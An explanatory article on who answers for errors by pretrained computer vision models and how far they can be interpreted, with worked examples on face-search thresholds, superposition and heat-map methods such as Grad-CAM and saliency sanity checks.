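# Accountability and interpretability of third-party pretrained computer vision models

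## How a vision model passes from its maker to its user

A computer vision model is a program that estimates something about a digital image, such as which object it shows, where the edges of a tumour are, or how closely one face resembles another. Nearly all current vision models are deep neural networks, which learn from example images instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Training a good one from scratch takes a lot of data, hardware and expertise, so many organisations start with a pretrained model, which someone else has already trained on a large dataset. They use it as it is or train it further. A hospital may read X-rays with a network that was first trained on ordinary photographs. A police force may search custody photographs with a company's software without any officer having seen the images used to train it.

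When a third-party pretrained vision model makes a harmful mistake, it is hard to establish why it happened and who should answer for it. Interpretability is the degree to which people can understand how a model arrives at its outputs, so it affects how well they can explain the mistake. Accountability means having to answer for a harm by giving an account, accepting blame or compensating. Both depend on what the model consists of and who handles it before it is used on real cases.

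### From pixels to an output

A colour image reaches the computer as a grid of numbers, three per pixel, for the strength of red, green and blue. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, comes to 150,528 numbers. The network passes them through a series of layers, each made up of many units, and every unit does one small calculation. In a common version it is

a = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

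The x's are the unit's inputs, the w's are its weights, b is a constant, and a is the unit's activation, which is its value for this particular image. The activations of one layer are the inputs of the next. Without a step such as replacing negative sums with zero, a stack of layers could do no more than a single layer. In a model that sorts images into categories, the last layer produces one score per category, and a final formula turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to one. Software often displays these numbers as confidence percentages.

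The weights determine what the network computes, and at the start of training they are random. The training software runs a batch of images through the network and measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones; this distance is the loss, L. It then works out, for every weight, which way a small change would reduce the loss, and moves the weight a little in that direction:

w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

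where η sets the size of the step. After many thousands of such rounds the outputs are mostly right. Nobody chose any of the weights by hand. The desired outputs may be labels that people wrote, or they may come from the images themselves, for instance when the network has to give matching outputs for two crops of the same photograph. This second method, self-supervised learning, lets a company train on hundreds of millions of images without labelling them. Once training ends the weights stay fixed, and using the model does not change them.

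Convolutional networks, which dominated the field through the 2010s, are built on the assumption that a useful pattern can appear anywhere in a picture. A unit in the first layer covers only a small window, say three by three pixels, which takes 27 weights for a colour image. The network applies the same 27 weights across the whole picture to map where the pattern occurs. First-layer patterns tend to be edges and patches of colour. Units in later layers combine the maps from earlier layers and cover more of the image, so they can respond to textures, parts and whole objects.

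A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches instead. An image of 224 by 224 pixels gives 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels, and the network represents each patch as a list of numbers. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) describes the model as a succession of transformer encoders. Each encoder first applies attention, which updates every patch's list with information from all the other patches, in proportions that depend on the image. A small ordinary neural network then processes each list separately. Because of attention, distant parts of the image can influence each other from the first encoder on.

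Both designs remain in use. *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification* (Tayebi Arasteh, Shaigan and colleagues, 2025) compared one model of each design on 816,183 chest X-rays from seven datasets. The convolutional network generally did better on adult patients, though often by a percentage point or less.

### Embeddings, scores and a face search

Just before its last layer, a network has reduced the image to a list of a few hundred or a few thousand activations, called the image's embedding. Training moves the embeddings of images that are similar for the task close together. Face recognition uses the embedding directly because most people the police want to find were not in the training data, so the network has no output category for them. The Congressional Research Service's *Facial Recognition Technology* divides the process into detection,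 feature extraction and comparison.

Suppose that a shop camera records a theft and an officer submits a still of the thief, the probe image. The software finds the face in the still and crops it. The network turns the crop into an embedding of, say, 512 numbers, for which the usual word in this trade is a template. The gallery holds a template for each of a million custody photographs, all from the same network, because templates from two different networks are not comparable. A comparator, which the National Academies' *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024) describes as usually quite simple code, takes two templates and returns one number, the similarity score. A typical choice is the cosine of the angle between them,

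s(p, g) = (p · g) / (‖p‖ ‖g‖)

where p is the probe's template and g one from the gallery. The software computes a million scores and sorts them.

Suppose the four highest scores, all invented here, are 0.71 for man A, 0.66 for B, 0.63 for C and 0.58 for D. The system reports only candidates who score above the match threshold. At a threshold of 0.64, the officer sees A and B. At 0.60 the officer also sees C, at 0.70 only A, and at 0.75 nobody. The threshold is a setting outside the network, which is the same in all four cases. A's score of 0.71 is a degree of resemblance on a scale specific to this network, not a 71% chance that he is the thief. If the thief has never been in custody, every name on the list is wrong.

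The US standards institute NIST (2021) measures the two kinds of error separately. The false positive identification rate (FPIR) is the share of searches for people absent from the database that return a candidate above the threshold. The false negative identification rate is the share of searches for people in the database that fail to return them. Raising the threshold lowers the first rate and raises the second. NIST also distinguishes identification, which uses a threshold above zero, from investigation, where the threshold is zero and a person reviews a fixed number of top candidates. An investigative search therefore always returns candidates, even when the person searched for is not in the database.

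False matches also become more likely as the gallery or the number of searches grows, according to the National Academies. If photographs of two different people score above the threshold once in ten million comparisons (an invented rate), and comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false candidate among N photographs is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁷)ᴺ. For a million photographs, that is about 10%. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that UK police search more than 19 million photographs. For 19 million, the chance is about 85%.

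A small change in a facial recognition threshold can change the number of false positives. Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition* reports a test of London police software against a watchlist of 178,000 images, which produced eight false positives with the threshold between 0.60 and 0.62 and none at 0.64 or higher. Those values apply only to that version of the software, and 0.64 might be lax or extremely strict on another vendor's scale.

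### What the buyer receives

Some vendors publish their models' weights. Anyone can then download the model, run it on their own machines, read every weight, record every activation, train it further, and keep the same version for as long as they like. Hugging Face is the main platform for these open-weight models. The weights often come without documentation, and even more often without the training data. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) found that 67% of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face came with a model card, a document on a model's uses, performance and risks. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) estimates that models with disclosed and available training data fell from 79.3% of downloads in 2022 to 39% in 2025.

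With a cloud service, the weights stay on the vendor's servers. The customer's program sends an image over the internet and gets back labels, bounding boxes or scores. The customer decides which images to send and how to use the scores, including what threshold to apply. Some services will also train an extra layer on examples the customer uploads. The vendor can replace the model without changing its address, so the same photograph may get a different score next month.

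Other models arrive inside a product, such as a phone, a scanner or a police search system. The buyer has a copy of the model but normally cannot inspect its internals, and works with the settings the vendor exposes. The copy can also become outdated. The UK's Police National Database runs face searches on software from the company Cognitec, and Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reported that it was using version 5.5 when the current version was 5.9. Cognitec said the upgrades in between had improved accuracy and greatly reduced bias, though this is the vendor's own claim. The National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, tested version 5.5 when it evaluated the software for the government because the police were using that version (NPL, 2025).

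### Using a model as it is, or changing it

The face search above uses the network unchanged. A developer with a different task, such as spotting pneumonia, needs different outputs. The method that takes the least computation is to freeze the network's weights and train only a new final layer on its embeddings. The developer runs every training image through the network once, saves the embeddings to disk, and then fits a simple classifier to them. *CanViT* (2026) did this for five versions of Meta's vision model DINOv3. Meta had supplied a final layer for the standard ImageNet photo categories only with the largest version, so *CanViT* trained layers for five smaller ones. All five matched or beat the best accuracy that Meta had reported.

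Fine-tuning adjusts all the weights in the network. For a network with an embedding of 768 numbers and a task with 14 possible findings, a new final layer has 10,766 weights to learn, including constants, whereas fine-tuning a common mid-sized transformer adjusts about 86 million.

Studies disagree about how much fine-tuning improves on a frozen network. *DINOv3* (2025), Meta's own paper, reports strong results with the network frozen, on tasks from object detection to depth estimation, and concludes that fine-tuning is not necessary. But Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues found that on chest X-rays, frozen embeddings from the DINOv3 model with 7 billion weights did worse than fully fine-tuned networks about one-eightieth its size. None of the models they started from had been pretrained on medical images, which may well explain the gap. A developer whose images look unlike the vendor's therefore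 has a practical reason to want the weights. With a cloud service that returns only labels, the developer can't even train a new final layer on the vendor's embeddings.

### The parties

The vendor trains a model and supplies it to others. The downstream developer builds a product on the vendor's model. The deployer, such as a hospital or police force, uses the finished product on real cases. The person affected is the one whose scan or face the model processes, and usually has no contract with any of the others. *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (2026), a survey of people who publish and reuse language models, instead uses the terms "producers" and "consumers". In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) call one organisation upstream of another if its inputs materially enable the other's AI work, and they stress that the same organisation can be upstream in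 one relationship and downstream in another.

Cognitec is the vendor for the police database. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the test explains that the ministry provides the database together with the national council of police chiefs, so the two act roughly as the downstream developer. The individual forces are the deployers, but they also influence which system they use. According to Wilding and Boffey, they complained that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects, and successfully lobbied to use a system known to be biased.

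Buyers also differ in how well they can choose a model. The Home Office held an open competition for a new national face-matching service and ran the bidders' algorithms in its own test environment. Few developers have the resources to do this. Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025), in *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, interviewed 16 practitioners and surveyed 86. Most were well aware that a reused model could fail, but their precautions when selecting one were often inadequate.

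### How common reuse is

Vision models are routinely reused on open platforms. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) counts 71,427 computer vision models among the 515,480 models on Hugging Face that carry a task label, about 14%. When Laufer and colleagues took their snapshot, the most downloaded model of any kind was an image classifier that flags explicit pictures. Longpre and colleagues, who analysed 2.2 billion downloads, found two vision families near the top of the all-time list: CLIP, which relates images to text, and YOLO, which locates objects. They also warn that downloads are only a rough proxy for use, because automated software repeatedly fetches old models. In their sample of the most popular models, the share of downloads going to image-embedding models fell from 14.8% in 2023 to 6.6% in 2025. Text generation's share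 was growing, so this fall need not mean that fewer people reuse vision models.

A model can pass through more hands between maker and user than the four roles suggest. Longpre and colleagues describe a layer of intermediaries who compress, convert and repackage other people's models. Three such groups accounted for over 22% of recent downloads, though they work mainly with language and image-generating models. In a wider map by Cen and colleagues, which covers 4,520 organisations and 37,472 links, the best-connected 10% of companies hold about 80% of the ties between companies. The map counts publicly reported relationships, not money, and it began with searches on 36 large model providers, so a specialist like Cognitec hardly appears in it.

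Once a model is in a product, it tends to stay. *When AI Models Become Dependencies* (Banyongrakkul, Zahedi and colleagues, 2026) followed 323 open-source projects through 4,988 releases. Developers added models but seldom replaced them, and they changed models about a third as often as they changed ordinary software libraries.

Defects spread along the same routes. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) examines 16,977 Hugging Face models that a public security database had flagged as unsafe, for example because the file can run hidden code when a program loads it. Open-source projects referred to 3,757 of them (22.1%), and the flagged models had 419 fine-tuned descendants and appeared in over 1,200 running applications. The team found no sign in the recurring patterns of code around these models that developers had checked where a model came from. The study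 covers security holes, not recognition errors, which no scanner flags. It also covers only public code, so it leaves out the cloud services and sealed products that much commercial and police use of vision models depends on.

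## Opacity: what complexity hides and what vendors withhold

In the shop theft example, man A's custody photograph scores 0.71 against the still. The officer cannot find out why the score was 0.71 and not 0.55. The vendor's engineers probably can't either, although they can read every weight in the network. The engineers do know whose photographs they trained it on, but the officer and everyone else outside the company do not.

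A system is opaque to someone, on a particular question about how it works, if that person has no practical way to find the answer. A question can also be unanswered because nobody has looked into it yet, which is different from opacity. If no one has measured how often a face search fails on photographs taken from above, the error rate is unknown, but a tester with enough such photographs could measure it.

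Jenna Burrell's article *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016) gives the usual account of where opacity comes from. It names three sources: secrecy by companies or states, a lack of technical training among people who want to understand the system, and the complexity of machine learning itself. *The Black Box is Usually a Choice* (2026), by the Oxford law professor Cofone, divides opacity in nearly the same way and proposes a remedy for each source. If a vendor withholds information, somebody should ask whether its reasons are sound. If the people affected lack training, an expert can interpret for them. If the system is too complex to explain fully, its makers can still describe what data went in, how they tested it and how often it errs.

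Lack of expertise is the easiest of these to overlook, because the information is already available. A defence lawyer who reads in the vendor's full test report that the false positive identification rate is 0.2% may conclude that there is a 0.2% chance her client is the wrong man. A statistician would know that the chance also depends on how many of the police's searches are for people who are in the database. If the police run 10,000 searches and only 20 are for people in the database, about 20 of the other 9,980 will return a wrong candidate. Even if the software finds all 20 of the right people, half the searches that return a candidate will have returned the wrong person.

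### A published network and a hidden rule

GoogLeNet, a convolutional network from 2014, has 6.8 million weights. Researchers can get its design, its weights and the ImageNet photographs that its makers used for training. In principle, they can also calculate any of its outputs by hand, though one image takes about 1.5 billion multiplications, or nearly 50 years' work at one per second. They would then have the right output and a record of every step, but they still wouldn't know why the network labelled the picture a beagle. All the remaining opacity comes from complexity, since nobody is withholding anything and more training in mathematics wouldn't help.

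Now suppose a company sells a service that rates passport photographs from 0 to 100 and fails anything below 60. Customers see only the rating. The rule behind it, invented here, is

rating = 0.5 × sharpness + 0.3 × face size + 0.2 × evenness of lighting

with each ingredient measured from 0 to 100. An applicant whose photograph has the values 90, 20 and 40 gets 45 + 6 + 8 = 59 and fails. The explanation takes one sentence: the face is slightly too small, and a face size of 24 would have been enough. The applicant can't know this, but a clerk at the company could tell her in a moment. A determined customer who guessed the three ingredients could even recover the weights from the ratings of three well-chosen photographs, because that gives three equations with three unknowns. The company can discourage this by charging for each photograph or forbidding it in the contract.

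A customer who submits a photograph and receives a number cannot tell from the number whether the model that produced it has millions of weights or only three. The customer therefore usually cannot check a vendor's claim that its system is too complex to explain.

### Why the makers cannot read their own model

Tax software is written from the tax code, so if the program gets a deduction wrong, an auditor can find the line that departs from the rule. Nobody has written a comparable rule for recognising a dog from the 150,528 numbers that make up a small photograph. The makers supply only labelled pictures, and training produces what *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) describes as internal algorithms that no programmer wrote. The network may identify dogs partly by grass or leads, and because no specification counts this as an error, an auditor can only point to the pictures it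 labels wrongly.

The inputs to a vision model are also hard to interpret. In a program that scores loan applications, one input might be the applicant's income, and an analyst can ask how the score changes when income rises. In a photograph, an input is something like the green value of the pixel in row 112, column 87, which might be part of a spaniel's ear in one picture and part of a lawn in the next. If the photographer moves slightly to the left, nearly all the pixel values change, even though the picture still shows the same dog. Because a single pixel has no consistent meaning across pictures, a weight attached to it has none either.

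This leaves the layers in between. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines a feature as any interpretable property that a network encodes, such as a curve. If every unit represented exactly one feature, people could label the units and read the network like a wiring diagram. Some units come close. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) points to units in the early layers of InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet, that clearly detect curves. But many others are polysemantic, which *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) defines as firing in response to many unrelated features.

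A layer can have polysemantic units, which respond to more than one feature, even when it has as many units as features. Suppose a layer has two units and only two features to represent, fur and wheels. Fur sets the units to (0.71, 0.71) and a wheel sets them to (0.71, −0.71). The first unit has the same value for both, so someone who looked only at that unit could not tell a cat from a car. The two units together still separate the features perfectly, but the features lie at an angle to the units. An investigator who found the right angle could undo the mixing completely. This gets harder when the network has more features than units.

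### Superposition with three features and two units

A layer with two units can hold three features if it stores them as three directions in a plane, each at 120 degrees to the others. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, use this arrangement to store red, green and blue, and the arithmetic is the same for features of a photograph. Let the directions be

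fur: (1, 0)  wheel: (−0.5, 0.87)  lettering: (−0.5, −0.87)

where 0.87 stands for √3/2. The first number is the effect on unit 1 and the second the effect on unit 2. If several features are present, their effects add up. (The units in this example can take negative values.) To find out how much fur is present, a unit in the next layer uses the two numbers of the fur direction as its weights and, as usual, replaces a negative sum with zero. Two more units do the same for the wheel and the lettering.

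Before the negative values become zero, the readout for fur works out as

readout(fur) = fur − 0.5 × wheel − 0.5 × lettering

and the formulas for the other two follow the same pattern. The −0.5 is the cosine of 120 degrees. In general, as Zhao shows, a readout equals the feature's true strength plus, for every other feature, that feature's strength times the overlap between the two directions. These extra terms are the interference. The table gives the results for five images, with the raw readout in brackets where it was negative.

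| Features in the image | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Fur readout | Wheel readout | Lettering readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fur at 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 (−0.5) | 0 (−0.5) |
| Wheel at 1 | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0 (−0.5) | 1 | 0 (−0.5) |
| Fur at 1, wheel at 1 | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 (−1) |
| Fur at 1, wheel at 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.35 | 0.8 | 0 (−0.1) | 0 (−0.7) |
| All three at 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With only one feature present, the readouts are exactly right, because the interference is negative and the last step removes it. With fur and a wheel both at full strength, the readouts show the correct two features, but each at half its strength. If the wheel is faint, it disappears from the readouts. If all three features are at full strength, the two units have the same values as for an image with none of them.

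Both units are polysemantic. Unit 2 rises for wheels and falls for lettering, and unit 1 reacts to everything. An investigator who knew the three directions could work out the features from the two activations if no more than two features were present. If all three are present, the activations don't contain enough information to recover them. As Ivanitskiy and colleagues point out in their colour version of the example, a strength of 1/3 for the first feature alone produces the same two activations as strengths of 1, 2/3 and 2/3 for all three. Nobody can distinguish these cases using that layer's activations, whatever their access or expertise.

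Whether the arrangement benefits a network depends on how often features occur together. If each feature appears in 1% of images, independently of the others, only about 2% of the images with fur also contain a wheel or lettering, and the layer makes no error on the other 98%. If each feature appeared in half of all images, interference would affect 75% of the images with fur.

Elhage and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, showed that training produces such arrangements without anyone planning them. They trained very small networks to compress five artificial features into two units and then recover them. When the features were always present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon. Neighbouring directions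 in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so one active feature also produces a false readout of 0.31 for each of its two neighbours. Subtracting 0.31 from every readout and then setting negative values to zero removes these errors. This lowers the true readout to 0.69, but later weights can scale it up again. Networks without the step that sets negative values to zero never stored more features than they had units.

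When a layer represents more features than it has units, the features have to share units, which Elhage and colleagues call superposition. Superposition is one cause of polysemantic units, but the example with fur and wheels at an angle shows that it is not the only one.

Superposition causes much less interference in large layers. For n directions in a layer of d units, the largest overlap between any two can't be smaller than √((n − d) / (d(n − 1))), a known bound that Ivanitskiy and colleagues build on. For three features in two units, the bound is 0.5, which is reached by spacing the directions 120 degrees apart. For 7,680 features in 768 units, a common layer size in vision transformers, it is 0.034. Two directions picked at random in such a layer typically overlap by about that much. A network could therefore hold ten times as many features as units with little interference between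 most pairs, as long as few features are present at once. For features that are either present or absent, Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove that a layer with the best-spread directions always identifies the right ones if the number present stays below a limit that grows roughly with the square root of d.

These results concern small or idealised networks, and Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was very unclear how much carries over to real ones. But if real vision models work this way, their makers cannot learn what a model represents by inspecting units one at a time. They first have to find the directions it uses among infinitely many. Researchers now do this mostly with sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to rewrite activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary.

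### Whether larger models are easier to read

If a shortage of units causes the mixing, a larger network might have less of it. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested this idea on nine models. The smallest was GoogLeNet and the largest had 89 million weights; some were trained on about a million photographs and others on 400 million. For each of 767 units, participants saw images that activated the unit strongly and images that hardly activated it, then chose which of two new images would activate it more. The team collected over 130,000 answers, of which 76,000 passed its quality checks.

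With real photographs as examples, participants were right about 80% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Results were similar for all nine models, and none of the newer ones did better than GoogLeNet. The 80% figure overstates how well participants understood the units, because the two new images were the most and least activating in the whole collection. When the researchers repeated the test on two of the models with slightly less extreme images, accuracy fell sharply, which showed that people could recognise what activated a unit most but had little idea of how it responded to other images.

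The study dealt with single units, so it could not show whether larger models have clearer features that are spread over several units. The test itself was also flawed, as Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues showed in *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026). They replaced the strongly activating examples with middling ones that carried almost no information, which should have left participants guessing. Participants still got 60.0% right for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, because they could often rule out the image that looked like the weakly activating examples. ResNet-50 had scored higher in the 2023 results, by 83% to 80%, but ViT-B/32 scored more than 26 points above its corrected baseline, compared with 23 for ResNet-50. The old ranking of models is therefore unreliable, though the correction does not show that larger models are easier to understand.

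Colin and colleagues designed two new tests without this weakness and extracted features with sparse autoencoders instead of relying on single units. In one test, participants studied examples of a feature and then clicked where they expected to find it in a new image. In the other, they described the feature in words. The team compared two transformers trained on labelled photographs with four general-purpose models that many developers now build on. Of these four, DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images alone, while CLIP and SigLIP learned from images with text. The team analysed about 13,400 answers from 377 people.

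On the clicking test, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, the label-trained model of the same size as the other four scored 86. CLIP and DINOv3 scored just under 80, and SigLIP and DINOv2 scored about 71. Participants' descriptions also agreed most often for the label-trained model. So the features of the models that developers reuse most often were harder to understand than those of an older kind of model.

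The effect of model size on interpretability is less clear because only the two label-trained models allow a comparison. The larger one scored 86 on the clicking test and the smaller one 80.3, but descriptions of their features were equally plausible. Colin and colleagues also report that interpretability did not correlate with performance at classifying or segmenting images. With only six models, though, a correlation must exceed about 0.8 in magnitude to be statistically significant, and several of theirs were clearly negative, down to −0.77. The data are compatible with either no relationship or more capable models being harder to understand. They don't support the hope that models will become easier to understand simply by getting better. Zhao still lists the effect of size as an open question.

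Participants were most confident about the features of DINOv2, the model on which they did worst in the clicking test. A developer who looks through a supplied model's features and feels that they make sense therefore has little evidence that they do.

### When "black box" is a choice

Cofone objects that organisations use complexity as an excuse. His main example is nH Predict, a program outside computer vision that the American insurer UnitedHealth used to estimate how long elderly patients would need care after leaving hospital. A Senate investigation found that the company's refusals of such care more than doubled after the program went live. According to a lawsuit, patients who appealed won about nine times out of ten, but fewer than one in 500 appealed. The company had these figures and resisted disclosure for years, until a court ordered it to hand over internal documents in March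 2026. The patients who appealed may well have had the strongest cases, so the figures don't prove that nine refusals in ten were wrong. Still, they were a good reason to investigate, even without understanding how the program worked internally.

The same goes for a face search. However complex the software is, the vendor can say how it assembled the training photographs, how it tested the software, and how errors vary by sex and age group. A police force can also say how many searches led to the arrest of the wrong person, if it keeps count.

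Vendors also argue that disclosure would let people cheat the system. Cofone replies that this is a danger only if people can easily change the features the system uses without acquiring the trait it is meant to detect. Vision models meet these conditions more often than his examples from credit and insurance do. Someone with a face-recognition model's weights can calculate small changes to a photograph that alter its score, which takes little effort and doesn't change who he is. That is a fair reason to withhold the weights of a police system, but not its error rates, which would give a cheat almost nothing to work with. Cofone accepts trade secrecy in competitive consumer markets but finds the case for it much weaker where public money pays for the system or where the system decides about people's rights. In both cases, independent auditors can examine the confidential parts under a non-disclosure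 agreement.

Cofone's objection therefore addresses much of the opacity that comes from secrecy, and it stops vendors from citing complexity to avoid questions unrelated to it. It doesn't help the officer who wants to know why man A scored 0.71, and Cofone concedes that engineers often cannot say exactly why an input led to an output. His conclusion that opacity "isn't a fact about technology" is therefore too strong, since people still can't interpret GoogLeNet even though nothing about it is secret.

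Complexity is partly a choice, however. A company that rates passport photographs can use a three-line rule instead of a network. No such rule is available for recognising faces or tumours, but vendors still decide how to train their networks. In the tests by Colin and colleagues, people understood features much better when the features responded to a small, definite part of an image. The training method for DINOv3 encourages such features, and DINOv3 scored almost nine points higher than DINOv2 on the clicking test. The two models differ in other ways too, so the method may not account for the whole difference, and nobody has yet shown that it doesn't reduce accuracy.

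## Heat maps: explaining a single decision

Nobody can tell from a network's weights why man A scored 0.71, but the vendor's engineers could at least investigate which parts of his photograph raised the score. An attribution map gives each pixel or region of an image a number for how much it contributed to one output. Software usually shows these numbers as colours over the image, so people also call the maps heat maps or saliency maps. They are post-hoc explanations, meaning that a separate method produces them after the model is trained, and that method can be wrong about the model.

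### Covering parts of the image

In occlusion, the simplest method, the developer covers one patch of the image with a grey square, resubmits the image, and records how far the output falls. The developer repeats this until the square has covered every part of the image. Suppose a classifier gives a chest X-ray a pneumonia score of 0.90 (the scores are invented). Covering the lower left lung lowers the score to 0.60, so that patch gets 0.30. Covering the metal letter that a technician placed in the corner lowers the score to 0.50, so the letter gets 0.40, which means it affected the score more than the lung patch did. Covering the shoulder changes nothing, and covering the heart raises the score to 0.95, so the heart gets −0.05.

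Occlusion needs only the model's outputs, so it also works on a cloud service if the service returns scores and not just labels. However, it takes many queries. For example, *Attention Without Grounding* (2026), an audit of heat maps from medical models, runs the model 256 times for each image.

The results depend on the size and colour of the square. The X-rays used to train the network contain no grey squares, so part of the drop in score may come from the square itself rather than from hiding what it covers. Occlusion also misses evidence that occurs twice. If the lungs contain two cloudy areas and either is enough for a score of 0.90, covering one leaves the score unchanged, so the map shows neither.

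### Grad-CAM

A developer who has the weights can produce a map much faster. The calculation used in training can also find the gradient of a class score with respect to each pixel instead of each weight. A plain gradient map shows these values, which measure how much the score would change if a pixel changed slightly. Two refinements, Guided Backpropagation and Deconvolution, give sharper maps, but for a photograph of a cat and a dog, their maps for "cat" and "dog" look almost the same.

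Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, avoided this by working with the last convolutional layer instead of the pixels. The layer consists of many activation maps, each a coarse grid of, say, 14 by 14 cells that records roughly where one pattern, such as a snout, occurs. For a class with score y, Grad-CAM first gives every activation map Aₖ a weight, which is the average gradient over its Z cells:

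αₖ = (1/Z) · Σᵢ Σⱼ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j)

It then adds up the weighted maps and replaces negative sums with zero:

L(i, j) = max(0, Σₖ αₖ · Aₖ(i, j))

The result L is the heat map, which the software enlarges to the size of the photograph.

Suppose the layer has only two activation maps of 2 by 2 cells, one for stripes and one for a dog's snout, and the class is "cat". The gradients for the stripes map are 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. Their average, 0.5, is the map's weight. The gradients for the snout map average −1, because a snout lowers the cat score.

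| Cell | Stripes | Snout | 0.5 × stripes − 1 × snout | Heat map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Top right | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 3 | −3 | 0 |

Three cells end up at zero for different reasons. The bottom left cell contains neither pattern. In the top right cell, evidence for a cat and evidence against it cancel out. The bottom right cell contains the strongest evidence in the image, but that evidence counts against a cat, so the last step sets the cell to zero.

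Selvaraju and colleagues included this step because they wanted to show what supports a class, and without it the maps sometimes highlighted more than the object in question. They also offer a second map, made by reversing the sign of the gradients, for the regions that count against the class. In the example, its four cells are 0, 0, 0 and 3, so the snout at the bottom right now appears. The top right is still zero, so whatever it contains appears in neither map. For vision transformers, *What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026) proposes maps that show evidence for and against a class.

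### Convincing maps and faithful maps

An explanation is faithful to the extent that it reflects what the model computed. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) defines this strictly for heat maps, requiring the map to mark every region that substantially influences the output and no others. Plausibility is how convincing the map looks to a person. If a pneumonia classifier relies on the letter in the corner, a map that highlights the lung will convince a radiologist even though it is wrong. A faithful map will highlight the letter and look absurd to the radiologist.

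Expert ratings of heat maps therefore measure plausibility. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, a radiologist examined 150 Grad-CAM maps from a network that reads three-dimensional scans. He judged that 37 of them highlighted the slice with the lesion and that none pointed to the lesion's core. We can't tell from his ratings whether the maps misrepresented the network or the network relied on other parts of the scan.

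Selvaraju and colleagues checked the faithfulness of Grad-CAM by comparing its maps with occlusion maps for 2,510 photographs. The rank correlation, where 1 would be full agreement, was 0.254. This was higher than the 0.168 for Guided Backpropagation, but still weak.

Another common check is to delete parts of the image in the order the map ranks them. If the map is faithful, deleting the top-ranked parts first should ruin the prediction quickly. *What Helps—and What Hurts* removed all 196 patches of each image one by one, once from most to least important and once in reverse. For its own method on ImageNet, the areas under the two resulting curves were 0.17 and 0.55 respectively. The difference, 0.38, is the faithfulness score. Attention rollout, an older method, scored 0.27. Such scores need careful reading because, as *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* points out, they depend on the size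 of the deleted parts, on what replaces them, and on whether the tester tracks the score of the predicted class or the true one.

### Maps of a network with random weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, found an easy way to detect maps that depend little on the model. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the maps before and after. Random weights contain nothing the network learned, so a map that stays the same cannot explain what it learned. In a second test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorised over 95% of them. On new images, this network did no better than chance. They compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

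Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed in both tests. Guided Backpropagation failed, and so did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Guided Backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map. In the first test, the maps from these two methods hardly changed, no matter how many layers the team randomised. They also looked very similar to the output of an edge detector, a program that marks sharp changes in brightness and uses no model or training data.

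Results for Integrated Gradients, a method that multiplies gradients by the pixel values, depended on how the team compared the maps. Someone judging by eye would have noticed little change, because the picture showed through and a bird remained recognisable after several blocks of layers had lost their trained weights. But the positive and negative values no longer matched those in the original map, and a similarity score that took the signs into account fell to zero almost at once.

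These failures cast doubt on an earlier result. Selvaraju and colleagues had shown 54 online workers maps from two networks that gave the same correct label, and the workers tended to rate the more accurate network as more reliable. On a scale from −2 to 2, their ratings favoured it by 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and 1.00 with Guided Backpropagation. Since both methods later failed the randomisation test, the workers may have been reacting to the two networks' different designs rather than to what the networks had learned.

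Later work has shown that neither passing nor failing these tests is conclusive. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls them necessary but not sufficient. In *AgroVisNet* (2026), a study of crop diseases, the maps passed one test by changing when the model's weights changed. In the deletion test, however, removing the highlighted pixels first lowered the prediction more slowly than removing pixels at random. The areas under the curve were 0.356 and 0.340 for two versions of Grad-CAM, against 0.225 for random order. According to the study, this happens because a leaf fills most of the picture and shows signs of disease all over, so plenty of evidence remains after one compact region is removed. A user would still be wrong to treat the highlighted region as the whole basis for the diagnosis.

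Whether a method fails the test can depend on the task. Guided Backpropagation passed in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), which used pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the label. The result can also depend on how similarity is measured. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), one method's maps before and after randomisation had a cosine similarity of 0.963, which suggests a failure, but the top 10% of regions overlapped by only 0.109, about what chance would produce, which suggests a pass. Researchers still use the test, with these cautions. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), for instance, acknowledges the test's known shortcomings and treats it as one check among others.

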